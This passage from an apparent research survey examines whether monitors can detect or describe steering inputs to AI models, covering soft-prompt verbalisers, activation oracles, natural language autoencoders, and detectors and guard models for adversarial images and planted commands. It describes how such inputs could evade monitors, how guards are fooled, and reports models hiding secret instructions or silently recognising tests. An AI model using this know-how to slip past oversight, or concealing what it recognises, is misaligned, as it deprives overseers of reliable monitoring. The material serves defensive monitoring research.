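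Another model could read the lens output, but its task would be harder than GPT-5's in the LatentLens study. GPT-5 had the picture and only had to judge whether a word fitted it, while a text-only monitor would receive "knife" or "upper" without the picture to check it against. Unreadable tokens would not be a useful warning either, since about a third of the visual tokens in harmless pictures remained uninterpretable even with LatentLens.

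The logit lens may also rank relevant information too low for a reader to see it. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and at layer 20 the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the hidden state at "Tower". Copying that state into a sentence about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The state therefore contained what the model needed to name the city, but someone who read only the top token would have missed it.

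A token in third place is still easy to find, but a hidden state can also contain information that doesn't affect the ranking at all. In the example with *open*, *the* and *door*, suppose that each hidden state had a third number and that every word's row had a zero in that place. The third number would never change the lens's scores, yet a later layer could use it to alter the other two. Real vocabularies contain many more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so few directions are completely invisible to the lens. But a change that hardly moves any token up the list can still be important to a later layer. A picture that makes positive answers more common might do so by slightly raising the probability of hundreds of cheerful words, none of which would have to reach the top five at any layer.

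## Having a model describe a vector in words

Verbalisers are methods or trained models that aim to describe in words what a vector encodes. If a vector slightly raises the probability of hundreds of cheerful words, a list of top tokens might not show this clearly, but the sentence "this makes positive answers more likely" would describe it well. If verbalisers can produce such sentences, the third premise may be false even for a soft prompt whose nearest words are nonsense.

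### Patching a soft prompt into a second prompt

A model can act as its own verbaliser. Ramati and colleagues used Patchscopes, a framework from 2024 for copying hidden states from one run of a model into another. Their version for soft prompts, InSPEcT, has three steps:

1. Run the model on a soft prompt of n vectors and record the n hidden states after a chosen layer.
2. Run the same model on a second prompt, which lists a few unrelated tasks with their possible answers and ends with n placeholder tokens. One of the listed tasks is "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear".
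3. At a chosen layer of the second run, replace the placeholders' hidden states with the recorded ones, then let the model continue the text.

If the model processes the copied states as one more task description, it should continue the pattern by writing that description out.

Ramati and colleagues used the five tasks from the waywardness experiments and three Llama models of 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each task they trained 12 soft prompts of between 7 and 56 vectors. They scored each description on the share of the task's answer labels it contained and on its word overlap with reference descriptions. The best descriptions contained every label and had an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. One of these, for film reviews, was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Others were much rougher, and they left TREC out of the results because its soft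 prompts and their descriptions were poor.

The descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate, and longer soft prompts were easier to describe than short ones. The link with accuracy is fairly encouraging for monitoring, since a soft prompt that barely works is also less of a threat.

The list of example tasks may have supplied some of the content, so the researchers also tried an empty second prompt. Given a soft prompt that sorts news stories, the model wrote "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!" and continued in that style. These words can only have come from the soft prompt, although three of the four correct topics are hard to pick out from the many others that followed.

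InSPEcT also revealed a bias that a publisher might not mention. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which certain words happen to go with certain answers. They then had the model describe the features it used for each answer. When a description contained one of these words, the model tended to give the matching answer too often, but there was no such bias on average when the words were absent. However, the researchers took the words from earlier work on SNLI, and a monitor without that list would have to recognise that an ordinary word in a description was a sign of bias.

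### Training a translator

InSPEcT depends heavily on which two layers the operator chooses, and most choices produce nonsense. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 possible pairs. Picking the best pair requires soft prompts with known descriptions, and a monitor has no such description for the soft prompt it is inspecting.

*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (May 2026) describes a model trained to put soft prompts into words. To get many soft prompts with known descriptions, the researchers had a language model invent 5,500 sets of five related labels, such as music, films, books, art and software, and write 100 sentences for each label. For each set, they trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors to sort the sentences by label. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to produce the list of labels from the soft prompt. They trained a second model on a more varied set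 of 539 tasks, including summarising and writing questions, each paired with its written instructions and ten paraphrases.

| Test | Measure | Translator | InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New label sets | Share of labels recovered | 0.80 | 0 |
| Film reviews, five levels | Share of labels recovered | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Type of answer (TREC) | Share of labels recovered | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 96 new general tasks | Word overlap with the instructions | 0.24 | 0.14 |

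InSPEcT scored zero partly because of the set-up. A full search for its best layers would have taken about 95 days, so the researchers used only 50 examples. On three of its original tasks, InSPEcT recovered every label. The translator was more robust, recovering all five labels from a soft prompt that sorted only 41 per cent of sentences correctly. This suggests that the link between accuracy and readability is partly due to a weakness in InSPEcT.

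The translator also added labels that weren't in the task. For a soft prompt that sorts sentences about five musical instruments, it listed all five plus the harp, cello and banjo. On general tasks it sometimes invented a setting. It described a task of judging whether one event could plausibly have caused another as judging explanations for plot holes, and it described the five-level film review task as sorting invitations and retweets. Both descriptions are fluent, so a reader couldn't have told from the wording that the first was partly wrong and the second entirely wrong.

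### Using a description as a prompt

Word overlap is a weak test of a description, because a generic sentence about classifying text will share words with many correct answers. A stricter test is to prompt the model with the description instead of the soft prompt. If the description captures what the vectors do, the model should perform about as well as it did with the soft prompt. This test works even when nobody knows the right description.

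The researchers had the translator write ten descriptions of each soft prompt for the general tasks, kept the one that worked best on training examples, and tested it on new ones. They scored the model's answers by their overlap with the correct answers. The soft prompts averaged 0.70 and the translator's descriptions 0.22, so the descriptions kept about 32 per cent of the performance. InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13 per cent. The translator's descriptions also worked on GPT-4o-mini, a model from another developer, so Llama was not the only model that could use them.

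The translator probably didn't cause most of the missing 68 per cent. In a separate check on the training tasks, the true instructions scored only about 0.24, so even a perfect description of the task would have kept only about a third of the performance. The rest must come from things the soft prompt learned that the instructions left out, such as the exact form of the answers.

Ramati and colleagues found that the form of an answer can matter a lot. One of their descriptions named all four news topics and an extra one, but using it as a prompt reduced accuracy from 95 to 8 per cent. Random guessing among the four would score about 25 per cent, so the model was probably not answering with one of the topics. With their description of the two-level film review task, accuracy fell only from 90 to 75 per cent.

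But the missing part could also include methods, shortcuts or unwanted side effects. The researchers acknowledge that they trained the translator to describe what each task was, not how the soft prompt did it. No training description mentioned a side effect, so the translator never learned to report one. If someone trained a soft prompt to sort news stories and also to praise one company whenever its name came up, the translator might well describe only the sorting.

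A score of 100 per cent would not rule this out either. Suppose a soft prompt ranks job applicants fairly in 999 cases out of 1,000 and unfairly in the other. A description that covers only the fair ranking would match its behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. A better test would compare the two sets of answers case by case, rather than by average score, and include the kinds of cases where a hidden effect would matter.

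### Training soft prompts to be readable

An alternative is to change how developers make soft prompts. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, the April 2026 blog post about the "Be concise." soft prompt, also tested whether Gemma 3 4B could explain what that soft prompt asked for. One answer mentioned being concise, but others were unhelpful, such as "Rewrite." A soft prompt for answering in Spanish made the model give every description in Spanish. The effect was obvious, but the model was following the instruction instead of describing it.

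The author then trained new soft prompts by putting the vectors in the blanks of sentences such as "Be ___." and "You should ___." The sentence varied during training, so the vectors had to work wherever a word or phrase would fit. The new soft prompt for conciseness closed 99 per cent of the gap between the model's outputs with and without the written instruction, compared with 97 per cent for the old one. The model now described the new soft prompt as "Be concise." and "Please be brief and concise." It described the new Spanish soft prompt in English, as "Please respond in Spanish."

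A harder target had no written instruction behind it. The author used a steering vector to turn the assistant into a brooding literary narrator, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. The soft prompt trained in sentences closed 66 per cent of the gap, and the ordinary one closed 76 per cent. When the model described the soft prompt trained in sentences, its answers included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator." It also told the user to speak for "Iaeb Jagthos", who doesn't exist. Several such answers would give a reader the general idea, but any one of them could be misleading. These are selected answers from one small model and three targets.

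Patel and colleagues had earlier reported a "fundamental trade-off" between readability and performance. When they searched for prompts made of five real tokens, adding a small reward for readability lowered accuracy on film reviews by ten percentage points. Rewarding only readability lowered it to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. With 15 tokens, the same two changes lowered accuracy from 78 to 69 and then to 50 per cent.

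However, they measured readability by the probability another GPT-2 model assigned to the wording, which is high for repetitive text. One of the resulting prompts was "Options" followed by "Info" over and over. The search therefore reduced accuracy without making the prompts much easier for a person to understand. The sentence-trained soft prompt for conciseness did no worse than the ordinary one, while the one for the literary narrator, which was not based on a written instruction, did ten percentage points worse. How much performance is lost by making a prompt readable may depend on the method and on whether the language has a ready expression for the behaviour.

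An operator could accept only soft prompts trained in this way. It would still have to test whether the description was complete, because a soft prompt can learn more than the phrase that fits the gap.

### Asking questions about hidden states

Translators for soft prompts work on the input vectors. Other verbalisers work on hidden states partway through the model, so an operator could in principle also use them on the hidden states that a picture or recording produces.

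Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four language models to answer questions about the hidden states of the originals. The user types a question with placeholder tokens, one for each hidden state. At an early layer, the software changes the oracle's own state h at each placeholder to

h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the hidden state under study. This rescales v to the length of h and adds it. Training used about a million examples with known answers. The questions covered instructions that the oracle could not read directly, yes-or-no facts about a text, and the words that came before or after the recorded states.

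The researchers tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma gave hints about a secret word but avoided saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed extra instructions in its prompt but never mentioned them. These instructions were written in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The oracle recovered them in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of the same kind.

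The Llama test is the closest of these to a planted instruction, though a text monitor could simply decode the base64. The oracles were also often wrong without any sign of doubt, so an operator could not have told the correct 59 per cent of answers from the rest.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it would inspect made the oracle less accurate. Their models each hid one of five secret words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time. The rate was 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word, and 35 per cent for those trained on a model hiding the same word. The word was still present in the oracle's own hidden states, but the oracle did not output it.

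A likely reason is that the word was present throughout training and never helped to answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. An oracle could learn to ignore a soft prompt in the same way if an operator trained it on a product that always runs with that prompt. In any case, an oracle's failure to mention something is poor evidence that it isn't there.

### Checking a description by rebuilding the vector

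An oracle's question can also suggest its own answer. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026, work without questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The first writes a description z of a hidden state h, and the second tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training reduces the average of

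‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 is perfect, the pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can reveal things that a transcript does not. In 10 of 16 safety and ability tests, the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 indicated in more than 5 per cent of transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested. In seven of those ten tests, the model never wrote that it was being tested. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4 per cent, from two conversations that were in fact about designing tests. Nobody can check directly what the model had recognised, but the rate generally fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were accurate.

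The descriptions also contain many false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text. The researchers therefore advise relying on general themes, especially ones that recur at several positions. They warn that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a planted behaviour may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can find it.

Rebuilding the vector accurately doesn't prove that the description is true. Suppose the first model always wrote "French" for Spanish, and the second always turned "French" back into the vector for Spanish. The rebuilt vector would be perfect, but the description would mislead every reader. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves a general version of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes between the two models by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating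 them into French. The second model still rebuilt the vectors nearly as well.

The same paper on monitorability tested whether a reader of the descriptions could pick the true account of a conversation over false ones that changed one or two claims. A reader given descriptions of the wrong conversations would score 0, and one who always ranked the true account first would score 100. The reader, a language model, scored 92 to 100 with the transcript. With the descriptions, it scored 12 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 19 when given an oracle's answer instead, and at most 7 when given the logit lens output. The descriptions identified which conversation a hidden state came from much better, so they conveyed the subject but few reliable details.

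A more relevant test for planted inputs checked whether the descriptions revealed when a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple classifier could detect this from the hidden states, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since tried to close such gaps in Qwen3-8B. Their version uses hidden states from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, and a short final stage of training rewards true claims. It did better than the original on most tests, but not at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and longer training did not help with that.

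In a test close to the case of a planted vector, the researchers added a vector for one of 58 concepts to the model's hidden states at layer 12 and checked whether the description named the concept. The original version of the verbaliser named it more reliably from the hidden state at layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, which it was designed for, so a verbaliser that uses only one late layer may miss something it could detect in an earlier layer. A monitor needs both accuracy and sensitivity, but the final stage of training reduced false claims while making the verbaliser less sensitive to the added vectors.

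The amount of text the model must generate is another limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing all 1,024 visual tokens that PaliGemma uses for one picture would take about half a million. Averaging hidden states over many positions would reduce the number of descriptions needed, but Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions mentioned secret words less often as the averages covered more positions.

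### Inputs that resist description

The main objection to this evidence is that none of the inputs was built to resist description. The soft prompts came from ordinary training, and the sentence-trained ones were meant to be readable. The secret-keeping models are a partial exception, but their training only discouraged them from writing the secret and did not reward them for misleading a verbaliser. These studies also did not try to describe the optimised pictures and sounds that change a model's answers.

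Descriptions have a limited length, so a verbaliser can produce only a finite number of them, while there are infinitely many possible vectors. Some descriptions must therefore cover infinitely many vectors, just as some words do in nearest-token decoding. This is a problem if vectors that share a description have different effects. When the same model both processes and describes an input, the input can also interfere with its own description, as the Spanish soft prompt did by accident.

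The waywardness experiment could be adapted to test this. Let V(p̃) be the verbaliser's description of a soft prompt p̃, and let t be a false description that the researchers choose in advance. They would look for a p̃ that meets two conditions:

1. |ℓ(p̃; D_test) − ℓ(p*; D_test)| < Δ
2. V(p̃) means the same as t

As before, ℓ is the average loss and p* is the best soft prompt of the same length. If Δ can be very small for almost any t, the verbaliser is no better a safety check than nearest-token decoding. If producing a false description always makes the soft prompt much less effective, the verbaliser is useful even though its ordinary descriptions are imperfect, because an attacker would have to choose between a strong effect and a misleading description.

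A full test would also need one team to make the inputs and another to describe them without knowing their effects. Some inputs should be harmless, to measure false alarms. Others should do an advertised task and also have a hidden effect in a small share of cases. Readers would choose between the true account, the publisher's claim and other close alternatives. The researchers would also type each description into the model and compare the answers case by case. They should run the test once with input makers who have never used the verbaliser and once with makers who have, because the second group may be able to evade a verbaliser that works against the first.

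## Detecting a steering input without translating it

A detector has an easier task than a verbaliser, because it only has to flag that an input is abnormal or that the model has started to behave differently, without describing what the input does. But most detectors work on the picture or recording, the input vectors or the hidden states, so a monitor that reads only text can't use them. It can only use checks on answers and tool calls.

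### Where the vectors lie

On a server meant to receive only typed text, every input vector should equal a row of the embedding matrix, and an operator can check this by direct comparison. A soft prompt fails the check even if its vectors are close to those of real words, as they were in the waywardness experiments. The check is useless on a server that accepts soft prompts or pictures, because harmless ones fail it too.

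A looser test would measure how far an input lies from ordinary language. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They argue that comparing soft prompts with words may therefore be misleading, and that someone could use prompts nobody can interpret to manipulate a deployed model. The finding concerns soft prompts in general, so being outside the language region doesn't show whether a prompt is safe.

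The embeddings of ordinary images can be as far from those of words as a soft prompt is. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that for most image patches, the closest word has a cosine similarity of about 0.1. The soft prompt for "Be concise." in *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* scored about 0.09, in a different model. A threshold that caught such a prompt would also flag most photographs. Vector length is no better as a warning sign, because Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens were longer than text vectors in every model they measured, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

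Fan and colleagues found that the visual tokens carrying a picture's content lie closer to words, and Shanbhag and colleagues found that image vectors occupy well-organised regions from the first layer. Ordinary pictures therefore make a better baseline than words. An operator could collect the vectors of many harmless pictures and flag any new picture whose vectors are unlike all of them.

It is unclear how well this would work on optimised perturbations. In MiniGPT-4, altered pictures that steered the model's answers had vectors almost as different from the originals' as an unrelated picture's would be. But an unrelated picture is still ordinary, so the altered picture's vector might still fall among those of ordinary pictures. A monitor also doesn't have the original for comparison and can only make new copies of the picture it received.

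### How an input reacts to harmless changes

Compressing or slightly blurring a photograph leaves its content recognisable, but may destroy an optimised perturbation because the perturbation is a precise pattern of small changes. An operator can give the model only the treated copy as a defence, or look for a perturbation by checking whether the treatment changes the model's response.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on the pictures that steered MiniGPT-4. For pictures meant to produce positive answers, JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, cut the share of positive answers from 44 to 23 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for unaltered pictures. For pictures meant to produce negative answers, it cut the share of negative answers from 33 to 10 per cent, below the 16 per cent for unaltered ones. DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to clean the picture, worked about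 as well, but it depends on pictures resembling the ones its model was trained on. The paper also describes random noise as effective, but in its own results noise raised positive answers to 66 per cent and left negative answers at 32 per cent.

Other researchers have had very different results with JPEG. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested JPEG on a picture jailbreak against Qwen-VL. *PrivMark* (2026) describes a perturbation people can add to their own photographs so that a model refuses to reveal private details. Shi and colleagues altered safe pictures so that a guard model would reject them.

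| Study | Effect of the altered picture | Before JPEG (%) | After JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Positive answers | 44 | 23 |
| *Seeing No Evil* | Successful jailbreaks | 92 | 6 |
| *PrivMark* | Refusals | 73 | 45 (mild), 24 (strong) |
| Shi and colleagues | Rejections by a guard | 78 | 71 |

JPEG compression almost eliminated one effect and hardly reduced another. An attack on robot-control models in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also survived, succeeding in 90 per cent of cases on one model and 100 per cent on the other after the strongest compression. On unaltered images, the models' failure rates were 23 and 14 per cent. A plausible reason for the difference between attacks is that some alterations depend on fine detail, while others change broader features that compression preserves.

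The type of treatment matters too. In *Seeing No Evil*, the jailbreak still succeeded 91 per cent of the time after light noise was added. Adjusting the colours by 10 per cent in one direction left the success rate at 85 per cent, while the same adjustment in the other direction cut it to 16 per cent. Trying several treatments is therefore safer. Attackers who anticipate a defence can also weaken it.

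To turn this into a detector, Zhang and colleagues compared the image encoder's vector for each picture with its vectors for treated copies of that picture. In MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.860 for unaltered pictures and 0.605 for altered ones. The figures were 0.496 and 0.310 in InstructBLIP, but 0.452 and 0.396 in LLaVA. The gap in LLaVA is about a third of the standard deviation among pictures of the same kind, so any threshold would misclassify many altered and unaltered pictures.

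A threshold set on one model would also fail on another, since unaltered pictures scored lower on LLaVA than altered ones did on MiniGPT-4. Even within MiniGPT-4, some treatments separated altered from unaltered pictures much better than others. Flipping the picture gave average similarities of 0.99 for unaltered pictures and 0.71 for altered ones, while blurring gave 0.62 and 0.55.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses the same idea to catch pictures that make a model misdescribe what they show. The system makes ten treated copies of each picture and compares the encoder's vectors. Its threshold flags 5 per cent of harmless pictures. If a picture is flagged, the model also answers the question from all ten copies, and the system checks whether the answers agree. This adds an average of half an answer per harmless picture. If the answers conflict, a language model combines them, keeping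 the details that most of them share. This is well suited to catching an object that appears in only one answer. A slant might be harder to spot, because two answers can describe the same objects in a different tone.

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measure how strongly a picture matches many general descriptions and how stable those matches are under weak treatments, then train a small classifier on the results. They tested this method on CLIP-style models, which match pictures with text but don't write answers.

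Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on recordings, hiding parts of each one and measuring how the model's predictions changed. The test had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.85. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results are useful evidence but too weak to justify blocking a recording.

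None of these tests measures intent. A photograph with a *PrivMark* perturbation would rightly look abnormal, though its owner only wanted privacy.

### Guard models that receive the image

A multimodal guard can catch harmful content that a text filter never receives. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, trained such guards on 1.5 million examples to rate the picture, the user's request and the model's answer separately, each on a five-level scale. Their 8-billion-parameter guard had an F1 score about 4 per cent higher than the previous best. They labelled the requests and answers by combining the outputs of three existing guards, which often conflicted.

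The labels record how harmful a picture's content is, but a steering picture can be dangerous even when its content is harmless. The altered share price chart that led LLaVA to present a fall as a chance to buy shows nothing violent or illegal. A safe rating from a guard would be correct for the chart's content, and the model's answer would probably be rated safe too.

Even visible content can escape a guard that judges the picture as a whole. *COMIC* (Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of an ordinary classroom with a short phrase in one small area. The user asks the model to complete a sentence with the phrase, and only the completed sentence is harmful. *COMIC* identifies what the user wants done and which parts of the picture the request could refer to, then judges each combination. It blocks the request if any likely combination is unsafe or the evidence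 is too unclear. Across four models, this reduced the success rate of one well-known written-word attack to nearly zero. But the method needs a region or piece of text to judge, and a perturbation spread over the whole picture may provide neither.

Guards also have image encoders, so they too are vulnerable to altered pictures. In August 2026, Shi and colleagues reported making four guards reject safe pictures in 76 to 86 per cent of cases, whatever harmless request came with the picture. They point out that users who keep getting false rejections may switch the guard off.

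Pictures built against one of these guards worked on the others less than 4 per cent of the time, so an operator could require a second, unrelated guard to agree before blocking anything. But guards often disagree, so this would also let through some harmful pictures that only one of them recognises. Sending the pictures they disagree on for further review would be better.

### Probes on hidden states

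Probes, the small classifiers that work on hidden states, take little extra compute to run because the model computes those states anyway. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic already runs probes on tool outputs to detect planted commands across many of its products.

Methods of this kind can score very well on attacks that use images. *HiddenDetect*, which measures whether a model's hidden states lean towards a refusal, was tested on three models. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.997 on one set of harmful requests with images and 0.76 to 0.85 on another. On the same sets, a detector that compares a model's answers across altered copies of an input scored 0.77 to 0.86 and 0.66 to 0.72.

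In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) stored the hidden states of known attacks and harmless inputs. For each new input, their system finds the most similar stored examples at several layers and calculates what share are attacks. With Phi-3.5, a small vision-language model, it reached an F1 score of 0.99 on images with no false alarms. *PVDetector* (2026) reports that, in tests on two models, another detector missed none of the commands written in images.

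The attacks in these image tests were mostly harmful requests and written commands. A picture that makes a model's answers more optimistic contains neither, so a detector that looks for harmful intent may miss it.

A high score can be misleading even for written commands. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to distinguish ordinary web page screenshots from ones with a malicious banner, and it reached an AUC of 0.998. When they replaced the words on the banners with gibberish, the probe still distinguished these screenshots from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.998. Its AUC for distinguishing malicious banners from gibberish ones was 0.489, no better than chance.

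The probe responded to more than the presence of a banner, since it scored 0.990 at ranking malicious banners above blank rectangles. It scored 0.718 at ranking them above banners with harmless instructions, which may mean it detected some of the instructions' meaning. However, this comparison used only five harmless instructions, and all the comparisons used 20 test screenshots of each kind.

Kale and Vishwanath found the same problem in six open text models. Without using the model, seven simple numbers, such as the length of the text and the position in the conversation, were enough to distinguish attacks from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Ordinary probes wrongly flagged 41 to 80 per cent of the matching conversations that contained no planted command.

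The researchers reduced false alarms by adding two kinds of training example: the same conversations without the attack, and harmless notices in the attack's format. False alarms on the clean conversations fell to between 4 and 27 per cent. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the typical probe still caught 95 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent. But in applications it had not been trained on, the new probe flagged only 58 per cent of plainly worded attacks at its default threshold, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary probe. A probe trained on altered pictures would need similar comparison examples, such as harmless pictures with the same amount of random noise.

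A probe may also detect a command without detecting whether the model will obey it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) raises this possibility about several such methods. Alarms from such a probe would overstate the number of successful attacks, as with commands in page images.

*AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that the middle layers of audio models contained information about a harmful request even when the model failed to refuse it. Its system checks those layers and activates extra safety components only when the risk looks high. Across six models, this reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9 to 0.4 per cent, with a small increase in refusals of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues found that their optimised sounds shifted the model's attention in a consistent way. A detector could look for that pattern, which doesn't depend on the content being harmful.

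### Ten hostile pictures in a million

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million images, ten of them hostile. A detector catches 90 per cent of the hostile images and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag nine hostile images and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 1,112 will be correct. If a person spent a minute on each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 167 hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only nine of the nearly one million harmless images.

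Few published tests are large enough to establish such a low rate. The *SALLIE* test set had about 1,000 harmless examples, including text. Even if all of them had been pictures and none had raised a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 false alarms per million. Rates can also change outside the laboratory. Azov and colleagues chose settings that kept false alarms to 0.1 per cent or less on one set of examples, but one version of their system then wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of new harmless texts.

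The operator can make the numbers more manageable by sending every flagged image to a second detector, or by checking only images that precede a risky action, such as sending data outside the company. The table is based on three assumptions: both detectors have the rates above, their errors are independent, and 10,000 of the million images, including all ten hostile ones, precede a risky action.

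| Arrangement | Hostile images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector on every image | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| Two detectors in sequence | 8 | 100 | 1 in 13 |
| One detector before risky actions only | 9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |

It is optimistic to assume that the two detectors' errors are independent, because an unusual but harmless picture may trigger both. In *VALD*, the second stage cleared only about 1 per cent more of the harmless pictures, leaving about 4 per cent flagged. Checking only before risky actions avoids this problem, but it misses any attack that only changes what the model writes.

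A detector that raises many false alarms can still be useful if the response to each one causes little disruption. Compressing a flagged picture and asking the model the question again is far less disruptive than blocking a customer. The first check also has to be fast. The screenshot detector that Du and colleagues built runs eight times as fast as asking GPT-4o to inspect the page.

### What an attacker's goal must reveal

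For many goals, the output does show signs of the attack, contrary to the fourth premise of the argument for undetectable steering. To steal a file, the agent has to send it somewhere, and to promote a website, the model has to name it. A monitor that already had the website's address on a list could find it in the output with a simple text search.

Tool calls can be harder to judge, because an attacker may leave the action looking normal and change only a detail. *ActGuard* (2026) describes an audit of each call just before the agent runs it. The agent lists the tools it might reasonably use next. If it then chooses a tool that is not on the list, the auditor searches the untrusted material for the passage that led to the choice. If the tool is on the list, the auditor checks where the call's details, such as a web address or command, came from.

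A picture that steers an agent may contain no written instruction for an auditor to find. It would still be suspicious if the agent used an email address that appeared in neither the user's request nor any text the agent had read. The address could have come innocently from the picture, for example if it showed a business card, so the auditor would also need a transcript of any words in the picture.

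Slants are the main case in which the fourth premise can hold, because a single positive answer is weak evidence of tampering. But evidence builds up over many answers about the same picture. At MiniGPT-4's rates of positive answers, each answer would multiply the odds of tampering by about 1.2 on average, if the answers were independent. If ten pictures in a million were hostile, a monitor would need about 64 answers to reach even odds that a given picture was hostile.

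A model's answers about the same image are not independent, because a photograph of a birthday party will produce many cheerful answers. A monitor that only counted positive answers would flag that photograph. It needs to compare the model's answers with those the model would have given about the same scene without the perturbation.

### Comparing answers with and without the picture

An operator can estimate this by running the model again. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) already does something similar for text. When an agent is about to take a sensitive action, the system leaves out the user's request or a piece of untrusted content and measures how much less likely the action becomes. If leaving out the untrusted content has the larger effect, the system cleans that content before the agent continues.

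The same comparison could work for pictures. Before an agent sends an email, the operator would repeat the step without the picture. If the agent no longer tries to send the email, the picture caused the attempt. That doesn't prove an attack, since a user may upload an invoice so that the agent will pay it. The operator would still have to check whether the user's request calls for acting on the picture.

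Questions unrelated to the picture give a cleaner test. A photograph of a dog shouldn't change how a model explains photosynthesis or whether it refuses an unrelated request. The operator could ask a fixed set of such questions with and without the picture, repeating each several times to allow for ordinary variation. The pictures that made LLaVA answer every request with the same advertisement, or email the user's messages to an attacker, would fail immediately. A text-based monitor could compare the two sets of answers without seeing the picture.

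This test would miss a slant that affects only answers about the picture, because the model can't answer those questions without seeing it. The operator could instead compare the model's answers with those it gives when shown a compressed copy, or a description by an unrelated model. In the JPEG test on MiniGPT-4, the model gave positive answers 44 per cent of the time with one version of the picture and 23 per cent with the other. The operator would need about 80 questions for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. That is too many for every upload but reasonable for a picture that thousands of people will ask about.

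A perturbation that survives compression would affect both the original and the compressed picture, so comparing the model's answers would not reveal it. Using a text description in place of the picture avoids this problem, but the description leaves out details, so some answers would differ even if the picture were harmless. The operator should therefore run the same comparison on many harmless pictures to find out how much difference is normal. The questions also have to cover the subject of the slant, because a picture that changes only what the model writes about one company would pass any test that never mentions that company.
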